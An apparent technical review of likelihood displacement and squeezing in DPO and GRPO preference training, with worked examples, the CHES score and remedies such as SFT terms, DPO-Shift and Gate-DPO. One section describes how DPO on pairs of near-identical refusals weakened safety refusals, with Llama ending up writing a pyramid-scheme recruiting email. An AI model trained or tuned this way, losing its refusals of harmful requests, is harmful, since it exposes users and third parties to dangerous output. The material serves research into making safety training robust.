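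The example keeps the output vectors fixed, but real training moves them too, which helps the preferred token. At the starting point, moving them would add 1.25 (the squared length of h) to the rate at which the logit of "No" changes, so that logit would rise at a rate of 0.25 instead of falling at a rate of 1. The logit of "Yes" would still rise at a rate of 3. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token could never lose probability if training moved only the output vectors. This is evidence that the "squeezing effect", which Ren and Sutherland worked out for a frozen hidden state, is not a complete explanation.

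Real output vectors allow unrelated tokens to gain a lot. In OLMo, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 1.62 along the vector for "No" and a perpendicular component of length 2.26. The perpendicular component was the longer one for all six pairs in the first table. Those six include the pairs of "Yes" and "No", for which nothing catastrophic happened, so its length does not separate harmful cases from harmless ones. It is also a poor predictor of the size of the fall. In Gemma, "No" minus "Never" was almost perpendicular to "No" (3.14 perpendicular, 0.16 along it), yet "No" fell much less than in OLMo.

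### A score for longer answers

The interference rule gives a general condition for displacement. Let g₊ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and g₋ the gradient of the rejected answer's. A small DPO step on the pair moves the parameters along g₊ − g₋, so the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

g₊ · (g₊ − g₋) = ‖g₊‖² − g₊ · g₋

The preferred answer loses probability when the dot product of its gradient with the rejected answer's gradient is greater than the squared length of the preferred answer's gradient. This can happen only if the rejected answer's gradient is the longer of the two.

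Razin and colleagues wanted something cheaper to compute than full gradients. They assumed that training can move every hidden state directly and independently, as if each were a free parameter. (In a real network, the same weights produce all of them, so moving one moves the others.) They also assumed very small steps. The change in the preferred answer's log-probability then depends partly on inner products between the hidden states at different positions in the two answers. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions at those positions. About 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they replaced every coefficient with 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

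CHES = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

H₊ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and H₋ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is the overlap between H₊ and H₋ minus the overlap of H₊ with itself. A higher score should mean more displacement. Computing the score requires running the model over the dataset once, without training.

The score treats nearly a third of the coefficients as if they had the opposite sign, which is crude, so it needs an empirical test. Razin and colleagues ranked 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by CHES. They took groups of 512 pairs from the bottom, the top and three points in between, then trained a separate copy of the model on each group. For every model they tried, ranking the groups by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much probability their preferred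 answers lost. In the low-scoring groups, the preferred answers gained probability.

Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict which pairs cause displacement, although an earlier paper had suggested that pairs with a small edit distance do. When the pairs were ranked by edit distance, the preferred answers became more likely in almost every group, including groups of very similar texts. The inner product of the two answers' last hidden states predicted displacement no better. Results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, were similar.

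CHES may succeed partly because it reflects answer length. Over 99% of the inner products between Llama-3-8B's hidden states for different answers were positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms and raises the score. One of Llama's lowest-scoring pairs has a 508-token recipe for crab bisque as the preferred answer and a 16-token stub as the rejected one. One of Gemma's highest-scoring pairs has 268 tokens of instructions for a braid as the preferred answer and a 564-token rejected answer. Razin and colleagues point out this pattern and use a length-normalized version of the score in their refusal experiments. But the 512-pair test used the original version and did not compare it with the difference in length alone.

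CHES also doesn't show where the lost probability goes. The theory has a formula for how any other answer's probability changes, but the signs of its coefficients are hard to know in advance. So CHES can predict that a preferred refusal will become less likely, but not whether the model will comply or refuse with different wording.

### Training on refusals

Razin and colleagues looked for catastrophic displacement in a realistic setting, where models that already refuse most dangerous requests receive further safety training. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model selected the preferred answer.

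Because the models already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. When asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama declined and offered other help in both answers. The two answers differed in little more than wording, but after DPO the model wrote the email.

Across the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. These drops are striking because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, and whenever a pair contained both a refusal and a compliant response, the refusal was the preferred one.

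To find the source, Razin and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, by about as much as with the full dataset. The drop from the non-refusal pairs is less surprising, since the preferred answer in those pairs complies. The evidence that choosing between refusals can teach a model to comply is the drop from the pairs with two refusals.

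The drop might have been smaller if they had trained with a lower learning rate. They chose the highest rate at which the loss was still lower after one epoch than before it, which was fifty times the rate in their one-word experiments.

### Remedies and the data they cost

Razin and colleagues compared three ways of preventing the drop. One adds an SFT term, −λ log π(y_w|x), to the loss on each pair. This contributes λ‖g₊‖² to the rate at which the preferred answer's log-probability changes, which is never negative. Another replaces the models' own answers with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, in which human raters had labelled one answer a refusal and the other a non-refusal. The last keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the preferred answers:

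| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the SFT term |

In the last row, the preferred refusals still lost a lot of probability after filtering, but the models refused more often. The probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless. So a fall in the preferred answers' log-probability is a poor warning sign by itself. Gemma's fell by 59.2 when training made the model less safe and by 45.7 when training made it safer.

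The filter mostly selects the pairs a person would, because pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tend to have low CHES scores, while pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tend to have high ones. The judge model had already labelled every answer, so a developer could have dropped the same-type pairs without calculating CHES. The score should be more useful where no such labels exist.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right pairs. Five percent of the training set is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32, so one epoch on them is a single update, compared with about a dozen for the full set. Razin and colleagues do not report a run on a random 5%, which would have been a useful comparison. Their separate runs on two-refusal pairs do support the idea that the type of pair matters, and fewer updates would not obviously make refusals rise. The comparison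 with gold pairs is also imperfect, because those runs used a fifth of the learning rate.

Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%. Beyond that, refusal rates fell again, so the method throws away at least 85% of the data. This matters little when the model writes its own answers, because a developer can sample more of them until one refuses and one complies. If the model never complies with a prompt, sampling won't produce such a pair, but that prompt hardly needs more refusal training. With human comparisons, discarding 85% of the data would be a serious waste, and an SFT term that prevents the drop while keeping every pair looks better. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also keeps all the pairs, but reduces the rejected answer's reward in the loss instead.

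Razin and colleagues conclude that developers should curate pairs with clearly distinct answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), however, argues that DPO's performance depends chiefly on the quality of the preferred answers, and that contrast within pairs appears to help mostly because it tends to come with better preferred answers. The gold pairs may also have had better preferred answers, because their refusals came from a varied set of models. But that argument is about answer quality in general. When training on two refusals per prompt makes a model comply, the lack of contrast is surely part of the problem, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* accepts that DPO has no learning signal when the two answers are nearly the same.

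Pairs with a clear contrast between the preferred and rejected answers can instead push a model towards over-refusal. This happened to one large Llama model in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), where the safety training used DPO and every preferred answer was a refusal.

### Whether large gradients did the damage

The gradient was probably not concentrated on the harmful pairs. Pairs with two refusals start with the same weight as any other pair. The rest of the gradient is the difference g₊ − g₋, which tends to be shorter for similar answers because more of g₊ and g₋ cancels. In the toy example, the pair "No" and "Never" pulls on the hidden state with a force of 1.4, about a third of the force of 4 that "No" and "Yes" would exert. Razin and colleagues did not measure gradient lengths in the refusal experiment, so this is an inference.

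The weights on different preference pairs can become very unequal later in training. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked GPT-2 Medium over 1,000 epochs of training on 100 preference pairs. The average log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected answers from −258.9 to −436.9. As the gap grew, the weights on the easy pairs went to zero, so the update came from the remaining pairs. The refusal experiment lasted one epoch, so such a split had much less time to develop.

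The models could also learn these pairs. The DPO loss fell, so the pairs were not hard examples by that measure. The SFT term made the preferred refusal more likely with the same models and data, so the failure comes from the DPO objective, which rewards only the margin between the two refusals.

The runs on two-refusal pairs alone suggest that these pairs caused the failure through the direction of their gradients. A method that reduces the weight on high-loss pairs, as FocalPO does, would therefore miss them, since all pairs start with the same loss. Switching to another preference loss may not help much either. Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers. According to *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026), many preference losses share the same local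 update directions and differ only in how strongly they weight them. To help, a loss in that family has to change the balance between raising the preferred answer's probability and lowering the rejected one's, as the SFT term does.

### Later evidence on the cause

Researchers have observed the basic effect many times. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both the preferred and rejected answers losing probability in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Most of this work concerns the falling probability of preferred answers, not the loss of refusals. Other papers support the idea that similar pairs cause the effect, although *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that they measure similarity in different ways. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes the effect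 more to the rejected answer's term, which can come to dominate the update.

A result from Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) seems to contradict the one-prompt experiments. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, they found that a single gradient step on one pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. Many preferred answers became less likely only when they took a step on a whole dataset. They attribute this to correlations in meaning between answers, which let the update for one answer affect another.

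The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. In many of Razin and colleagues' runs, the preferred token's probability also rose at first and fell only later, so a test that stops after one step would miss the fall. Kim and colleagues also derive their expectation for a single pair from a formula in which an answer's probability responds only to its own gradient. The formula leaves out the cause of displacement within a pair, which is the overlap between the preferred and rejected answers.

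The result with many pairs fits another part of Razin and colleagues' theory. For one-token answers, they work out how training on a pair for prompt B affects the preferred answer to prompt A. Training on B's pair makes that answer less likely if the same token is B's rejected answer. It can also do so when the two pairs have no token in common, if the prompts have similar hidden states and the model, given prompt A, assigns a higher probability to B's preferred token than to B's rejected token. In the one-word dataset, the hidden states of every two prompts had a positive inner product in all three models. Adding data can therefore worsen displacement even when no token is preferred in one example and rejected in another.

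A similar effect appears in reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a problem, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem. They applied one GRPO update for each problem that had both right and wrong answers, resetting the model each time. On some problems, the correct answers gained very little probability or lost some. The wrong answers to the worst-affected problems were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format, as the similarity account would predict. The study's theory makes the same assumption about free hidden states as the CHES analysis, so their agreement is not fully independent. *On Group Relative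 Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools and also names similarity between right and wrong answers as a cause.

Deng, Ren and colleagues object to filtering because it wastes data and does nothing for correct answers that gain too little probability. When they removed the penalty on wrong answers, correct answers gained far more probability on many problems, several times as much on some. But one of their models had an average benchmark score 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO. So the penalty helps even where it holds correct answers back. Their own method keeps the penalty but weakens it on the tokens where it lowers the probability of correct answers. It scored better than ordinary GRPO on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

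*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) provides some further support for the SFT term. It combined the term with a length-normalized version of DPO and found little of the decline in the preferred answers' probability. It did not test training without the term, so it does not show how far the probability would otherwise have fallen.

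## Pushing down an answer the model already finds unlikely

Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The rejected answer often comes from another model or a human writer, so it may have been very unlikely under the model in training from the start. DPO still pushes it down, because every pair starts with the same weight. Ren and Sutherland showed that lowering the probability of such an answer mostly takes probability from other answers and adds it to whatever was already most likely under the model. They call this the squeezing effect.

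### One step on four answers

Suppose a model gives four possible answers, A to D, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001. A step that lowers one answer reverses the usual cross-entropy update. The logit of that answer falls by one minus its probability, and every other logit rises by its own probability. With a step size of 1 on the logits, the probabilities become:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
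| Start | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| After pushing down D | 0.680 | 0.252 | 0.068 | 0.0002 |
| After pushing down A | 0.438 | 0.441 | 0.119 | 0.001 |

Pushing down D raises A's probability by 0.080. Less than 0.001 of this comes from D, which had almost no probability to lose, and the rest comes from B and C. Yet the gradient on the logits is larger for D, with a length of 1.21 compared with 0.51 for A.

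B and C lose because their logits rise by less than the average. An answer's log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average change over all the logits. So when a small step lowers answer y, another answer i gains only if

p_i > (sum of all the squared probabilities) − p_y

When D is lowered, the threshold is 0.459, which only A exceeds. When A is lowered, the threshold is −0.14, so all the other answers gain. The sum of squares is larger when the distribution is more peaked, which explains why squeezing gets worse, as Ren and Sutherland describe, when the model is more confident and when the lowered answer is less likely. They also prove that, for a simple classifier with a softmax output, the lowered answer always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains.

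*Rethinking DPO* instead attributes the problem to a factor of 1/π(y_l|x) in the gradient, which grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. But that gradient is taken with respect to the probability. The derivative of the probability with respect to the logits contains π(y_l|x), which cancels the factor. For a single token, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits has a norm of at most √2.

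The example leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred answer. If B were the preferred answer and D the rejected one, and both were single tokens, the two pushes would act on the same logits and nearly everything would cancel, leaving B's logit up by 1 and D's down by 1. B's probability would rise from 0.3 to 0.54. Squeezing can lower the preferred answer's probability only if the two pushes act in different contexts. They normally do with longer answers, because after the first word on which the answers differ, the model predicts each one's next token from a different text. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work.

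### What moved during DPO

To see where the probability goes in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs of answers from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many answers besides the two in the pair, including ChatGPT's rewordings of both, good answers to other prompts, and random strings of words.

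During SFT on the preferred answers, the likelihood of those answers rose steadily, while that of similar answers rose a little and then fell back. During DPO, the likelihood of nearly every text fell, though in some runs the preferred answer's likelihood rose for a while first. Preferred answers lost likelihood more slowly than their rewordings, and rejected answers lost it faster than theirs, so each push had its intended effect relative to similar texts.

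The missing probability moved to the model's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probability of the most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs of DPO, while SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves from −130 to −90. The rise shows that the model's predictions became much more peaked, but the total does not describe an answer the model would write, because the most likely token can change during training and need not follow from the most likely token before it. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the more peaked predictions are why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

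The size of the effect varies a lot. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, the same kind of total rose by only 5.85 for Pythia 410M on HH-RLHF, while the preferred answers lost 11.90. With LLaMA 7B, the preferred answers lost 0.06 on the same dataset and gained 1.13 on UltraFeedback.

The effect of SFT length also supports the squeezing account. The longer Ren and Sutherland ran SFT before DPO, the faster the tracked answers fell during DPO, as expected if SFT had made the distribution more peaked. Ren adds that a badly placed downward push can also affect other prompts through interference between examples.

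### Raising both answers first

If the trouble comes from pushing down unlikely answers, one solution is to make those answers more likely first. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers, then DPO as usual. Of the four answers, this makes D more like A. SFT then teaches the model some answers that DPO will push down, but in many pairs the rejected answer is also a reasonable reply.

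They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with two epochs of SFT, and had two judge models compare the replies to 1,000 test questions with those of a model trained the normal way. The table gives the win rate of the model trained on both answers:

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

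The model started slightly behind and ended ahead. It had seen twice as many answers during SFT, but the first row makes it unlikely that extra SFT alone explains the lead. The judges disagree about the size of the lead, and with about 1,000 comparisons, 51.5% is not clearly different from 50%. The comparison also left out degenerate replies. Ren and Sutherland say these were less common with their method, so the comparison may understate the benefit.

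The preferred answers still lose probability, though. In the Pythia 410M runs of *Gradient-Gated DPO*, they lost 12.2 after SFT on both answers and 11.9 without it. Unrelated answers lost 20.3 with that SFT and 27.6 without it. So SFT on both answers reduces squeezing somewhat, but something else must also be lowering the probability of the preferred answers.

### Two answers that share a gradient

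The two pushes also interact through the parameters, even when they act on different logits. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. As before, g₊ and g₋ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and a small DPO step changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to ‖g₊‖² − g₊ · g₋. By the same reasoning, the rejected answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

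g₊ · g₋ − ‖g₋‖²

The preferred answer gains only if its squared gradient length is greater than the inner product. The first change minus the second is proportional to ‖g₊ − g₋‖², which is never negative, so the margin widens whatever happens to the two answers separately. If the constant of proportionality is 1, small changes in the gradients give quite different outcomes:

| Length of g₊ | Length of g₋ | Cosine of the angle | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
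|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | −3.2 | +3.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | +2.8 | +0.2 | +2.6 |

The case in the last row could matter for safety training, because a dangerous rejected answer would become more likely while the loss fell. In one of Yuan and colleagues' runs, with Mistral 7B on a dataset of summaries, both the chosen and rejected answers gained probability overall.

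*DPO-Shift* indicates roughly how common each case is at the start of training. For Llama 3 8B after SFT, the inner product was positive on 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs and smaller than the rejected answer's squared gradient length on 81.7%. On the remaining 18% or so, a small DPO step on the pair alone would raise the rejected answer's probability or leave it unchanged. The paper's averages also imply that the inner product was only about 18% of the rejected answer's squared gradient length. If the preferred answers' gradients were similar in length, an inner product that small would not make a typical preferred answer's probability fall. This fits the earlier finding that preferred answers often gain probability at first and lose it later.

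The inner product is large mostly because the two answers share text. Yuan and colleagues analyse two answers that differ in a single token in the middle, in a simplified setting where training adjusts the logits directly. They assume that the model finds the shared ending more likely after the preferred token than after the rejected one. A DPO step then makes the preferred token more likely and leaves the probabilities of the tokens before it unchanged. It makes the tokens after it less likely, because pushing down the rejected answer also pushes down the ending that both answers share. The preferred answer therefore loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

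They tested this by training GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer gained probability when the two answers were "Positive." and "Negative." It lost probability when the word "sentiment" was added to both, and lost more when they shared a longer ending. The cosine between the two gradients was negative for the one-word answers, but positive for answers with a shared ending, and it increased with the length of that ending.

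The condition itself predicted less well. Yuan and colleagues report that it was never violated in the runs with shared endings, even though the preferred answers became less likely. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. Interference between prompts may be another reason. The condition covers only one pair at a time, but in this dataset the preferred answer to every positive tweet is the rejected answer to every negative one. Gradient entanglement therefore explains which texts cause trouble better than it predicts when a preferred answer will become less likely.

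### Changing the balance between the two pushes

Suppose a loss pushes the preferred answer up with strength a and the rejected answer down with strength b. The preferred answer then becomes more likely if g₊ · g₋ is less than (a/b)‖g₊‖², and the rejected answer becomes less likely if g₊ · g₋ is less than (b/a)‖g₋‖². DPO sets a equal to b. Several remedies raise a/b, which makes it easier to raise the preferred answer's probability but harder to lower the rejected answer's.

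DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this only when the preferred answer has fallen below its starting probability. Writing r for the implicit reward, its loss is

loss = −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) − λ max(0, −r(y_w)) )

While the penalty is active, a/b is 1 + λ, or 51 with the λ of 50 that Ren and Sutherland cite. In the middle row of the table above, a step would then raise the preferred answer by 49.8 instead of lowering it by 0.2. But it would raise the rejected answer even more, by 57.2, so the margin would shrink until the preferred answer had recovered.

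DPO-Positive does not guarantee that the preferred answer stays above its starting probability. *Rethinking DPO* points out that the loss can still approach its minimum if the rejected answer's probability goes to zero. Suppose β = 0.1 and the preferred answer has lost 1 unit of log-probability, or 63% of its probability. The loss returns to its starting value once the rejected answer has lost 51 units, and it falls further as the rejected answer loses more. Rejected answers can lose that much in long training runs. Still, the penalty seems to work in practice. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the summaries with nine losses, the probability of the preferred answers rose consistently with DPO-Positive and with the three losses that include an SFT term, and tended to fall with ordinary DPO.

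Under DPO, the upward push is β times the pair's weight, and an SFT term with weight α adds α to it. DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows but α stays the same, so a/b, the ratio of the upward push to the downward push, keeps increasing. On a single pair, the preferred answer must eventually become more likely unless its gradient vanishes. However, the SFT term can dominate training. With β = 0.1, DPO's push starts at 0.05, so α = 1 is already 20 times as large at the first step. *Rethinking DPO* warns that the model may then drift far from the reference model and overfit. In its example with one pair, α = 0.1 did not fix DPO's faults, α = 1 worked well and α = 10 was too strong.

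This is less of a problem if the SFT term is divided by the length of the answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, did this with α = 1, so for a 100-token answer the term adds only 0.01 to DPO's 0.05. They sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from Llama 2 70B Chat, then paired right solutions with wrong ones. After one round of training, the test accuracies were:

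| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the right solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1% |

The right solutions lost probability under DPO alone but gained it when the loss included the SFT term. The margin between right and wrong solutions kept growing in both cases, so the term did not stop the model from separating them. SFT alone raised the wrong solutions almost as much as the right ones, which may be why it did worse than the combination. Running SFT before DPO, instead of adding the term to the loss, gave only 60.3%. The SFT term also kept refusal rates from falling in the experiments described earlier.

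DPO-Shift weakens the downward push by multiplying the rejected answer's reward by a factor f between 0 and 1, so a/b is 1/f. The *DPO-Shift* paper proves that one small step gives the preferred answers more probability than DPO would, provided that the inner products of the gradients are positive on average, but their probability may still fall. In the middle row of the table above, f would have to be below 0.83 to stop the fall. The drawback is a smaller reward margin, and the share of test pairs with a positive margin dropped steadily as f decreased.

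A factor close to 1 can have a surprisingly large effect, presumably because small imbalances add up over thousands of steps. With f = 0.95, Llama 3 8B kept nearly the same reward accuracy as with DPO, but its perplexity on the preferred test answers was 4.5 instead of 19.0. (Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities.) With f = 1.05, which strengthens the downward push, the model soon wrote unreadable text.

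Better perplexity did not reliably lead to better answers. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores replies out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 with DPO and 6.74 with f = 0.9, but 6.44 with f = 0.95 and 6.12 with f = 0.5. Of the 16 settings, including schedules that change f during training, 7 beat DPO with Llama and 3 did with Qwen 2 7B. A developer would need to tune f for each model and might still see no improvement over DPO.

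Two other proposals have stronger guarantees in theory. Bounded-DPO, from *Rethinking DPO*, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture, λ times the current probability plus 1 − λ times the reference model's. The mixture can't fall below the reference model's term, so making the rejected answer less likely eventually stops reducing the loss. If the loss on a pair never rises during training, the preferred answer keeps at least 1 − λ times its starting probability, but when training on many pairs, the loss on one of them may well rise at times. Yuan and colleagues propose scaling g₊ and g₋ to the same length before subtracting. To first order, a step on one pair can then never make the preferred answer less likely or the rejected one more likely. In the middle row, the changes would be +0.4 and −0.8. This method requires a separate gradient for each answer, which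 would probably slow the training of large models.

### Weakening the push only where it squeezes

DPO-Shift applies the same factor to every pair, but the squeezing account suggests that the downward push does harm mainly when the rejected answer is already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* introduces a method, Gate-DPO, that multiplies each rejected answer's reward by its own factor:

g = σ( 50 (s − 0.1) )

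Here s is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the answer's tokens. The factor is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.08 at s = 0.05. Training recalculates it as the model changes. With Pythia 410M on HH-RLHF, the average log-probabilities changed as follows:

| Loss | Margin | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
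| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO and Cal-DPO both discourage the margin from growing without limit (Cal-DPO ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets). Neither accounts for whether the rejected answer is already unlikely. IPO still achieves about five sixths of Gate-DPO's improvement in the preferred answers, so most of the benefit may come from pushing less in total. But at exactly the same margin, unrelated answers lost 7.82 with IPO and 1.42 with Gate-DPO, so choosing where to push less also seems to help, as the squeezing account predicts. A better test would compare Gate-DPO with a version that applies its average gate uniformly to every example.

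The preferred answers gained probability under Gate-DPO in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The evidence that the replies improved is weaker. Judges preferred models trained with gates in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts.

### Fresh answers from the model itself

On-policy sampling, which draws the answers from the model being trained, avoids many pushes on unlikely answers without changing the loss. It also makes the pushes partly cancel. If training lowered every answer exactly as often as the model gives it, the changes to each logit would cancel to first order, but real training lowers only the rejected answers. Pushing down B, which the model gives 30% of the time, still lowers C's probability from 0.099 to 0.081 and raises A's to 0.81.

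The answers also have to be resampled during training. An answer that was likely when the model produced it can become unlikely within a few steps, so a dataset sampled once before training gives only temporary protection. Suppose training keeps pushing down A, which was the most likely answer at first. B and C gain from the first two steps, but by then A's probability is only 0.23. The third step cuts A to 0.07 and C from 0.125 to 0.097, while B rises to 0.83. Kim and colleagues give another reason to resample in rounds. In their theory, DPO gets no direct signal about answers missing from its data, and new samples can include good answers that the first dataset lacked.

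On-policy sampling does not remove gradient entanglement. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, correct solutions lost probability under DPO even though the model had written nearly all of them. The models in the refusal experiments had also written their own answers. Two samples from the same model often share much of their wording, which makes their gradients overlap. On-policy data therefore helps most when it replaces rejected answers from a very different writer, and least when the model's own answers are nearly alike. A drop in the preferred answer's probability is not always a problem. *AIPO* (2024), which studies training in rounds, found that one variant of DPO kept improving while both answers lost probability. Its final method still adds an SFT term as a precaution.

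Reinforcement learning normally trains a model on answers it has just generated, but recent work finds squeezing there too. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that a negative update on a sampled token raises the logit of every alternative in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative's logit rises most. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same rule and warns that valid but rarer lines of reasoning gain almost nothing from it. *SPS* (2026) partly attributes the less varied answers of models trained with GRPO to squeezing.

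The danger is probably smaller for very unlikely tokens than these accounts suggest. The formulas in *Beyond the Sampled Token* and *Anchored Policy Optimization* also multiply the update by the sampled token's probability. For D in the four-answer example, this makes the step a thousand times smaller, and B and C barely move. GRPO divides by the token's probability at the time of sampling, which cancels this factor at first, but a token with a probability of 0.001 comes up only about once in a thousand samples. Ren and Sutherland observe that PPO, the older algorithm GRPO builds on, avoids large downward pushes on unlikely tokens. In reinforcement learning, most squeezing should therefore come from wrong tokens of moderate probability, like B, because pushing them down raises the favourite and lowers rarer alternatives.

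## Preference pairs too difficult for the model being trained

Training on some preference pairs may make a model worse in general, not only on similar prompts. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that chat models gave better answers when DPO skipped the pairs that were hardest for them, which made up as much as half of the data. They conclude that these pairs exceed the model's capacity. Their evidence that the pairs do harm is fairly good, but their explanation is less well supported.

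### How they measured difficulty

Gao and colleagues use two measures of difficulty, both calculated from the implicit reward margin. The learned step is the earliest training step after which a pair's margin stays above 0.4. They calculate it only for held-out pairs, so a pair can't look easy just because it appeared early in training. They trained each of four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, ten times, using a different subset of UltraFeedback each time. The margins of 300 test pairs crossed the threshold in much the same order in all 40 runs.

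Finding the learned step requires evaluating the model after every update, which is too slow for a whole dataset, so Gao and colleagues use validation loss instead. They split the data at random into two halves, train a helper model on each half with DPO, and record its loss on the pairs in the other half. They do this for three splits, training six helper models in total, and average the three losses for each pair. The rank correlation between the average learned step and the average validation loss was above 0.92 for each of the four models.

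The correlation between validation loss and the learned step is unsurprising because both depend on the same margin. Validation loss is −log σ(margin) at the end of training, and the learned step is when that margin passed 0.4, so a pair whose margin grows quickly will pass early and end with a low loss. The correlation still shows that validation loss is a good substitute for the learned step.

Neither measure involves training on the pair itself. The loss on a held-out pair falls only if training on other pairs lowers it, so a high validation loss means that the model does not learn this preference from the rest of the data. The pair may require a skill the model lacks, but it may also be mislabeled or unlike anything else in the data, so a high loss does not necessarily mean that the pair is unlearnable.

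### What happened when the difficult pairs arrived

The main experiment used SFT versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and two datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller, more carefully labeled Argilla-7k. Gao and colleagues trained each model with DPO in three separate runs of one pass each. The first run used all the pairs in random order, the second used all of them from easiest to hardest, and the third used only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of Argilla-7k, in random order. During training, they tracked the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with the reward model ArmoRM as the judge.

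In the sorted runs, the win rate fell once training reached the difficult pairs. Training on only the easy pairs worked better than ordinary DPO, and about equally well whether the pairs were sorted or shuffled, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult pairs. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% over the four models. Gao and colleagues had tuned the learning rate for the random-order runs and reused it for the others, which favoured ordinary DPO.

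The damage was greater on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain labelling errors, than on Argilla-7k. This suggests that labelling errors explain some of the damage.

### What the controls rule out

Gao and colleagues tested three simpler explanations with Mistral 7B on Argilla-7k. They first reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. The win rate still dropped, so they concluded that label noise is not the primary cause.

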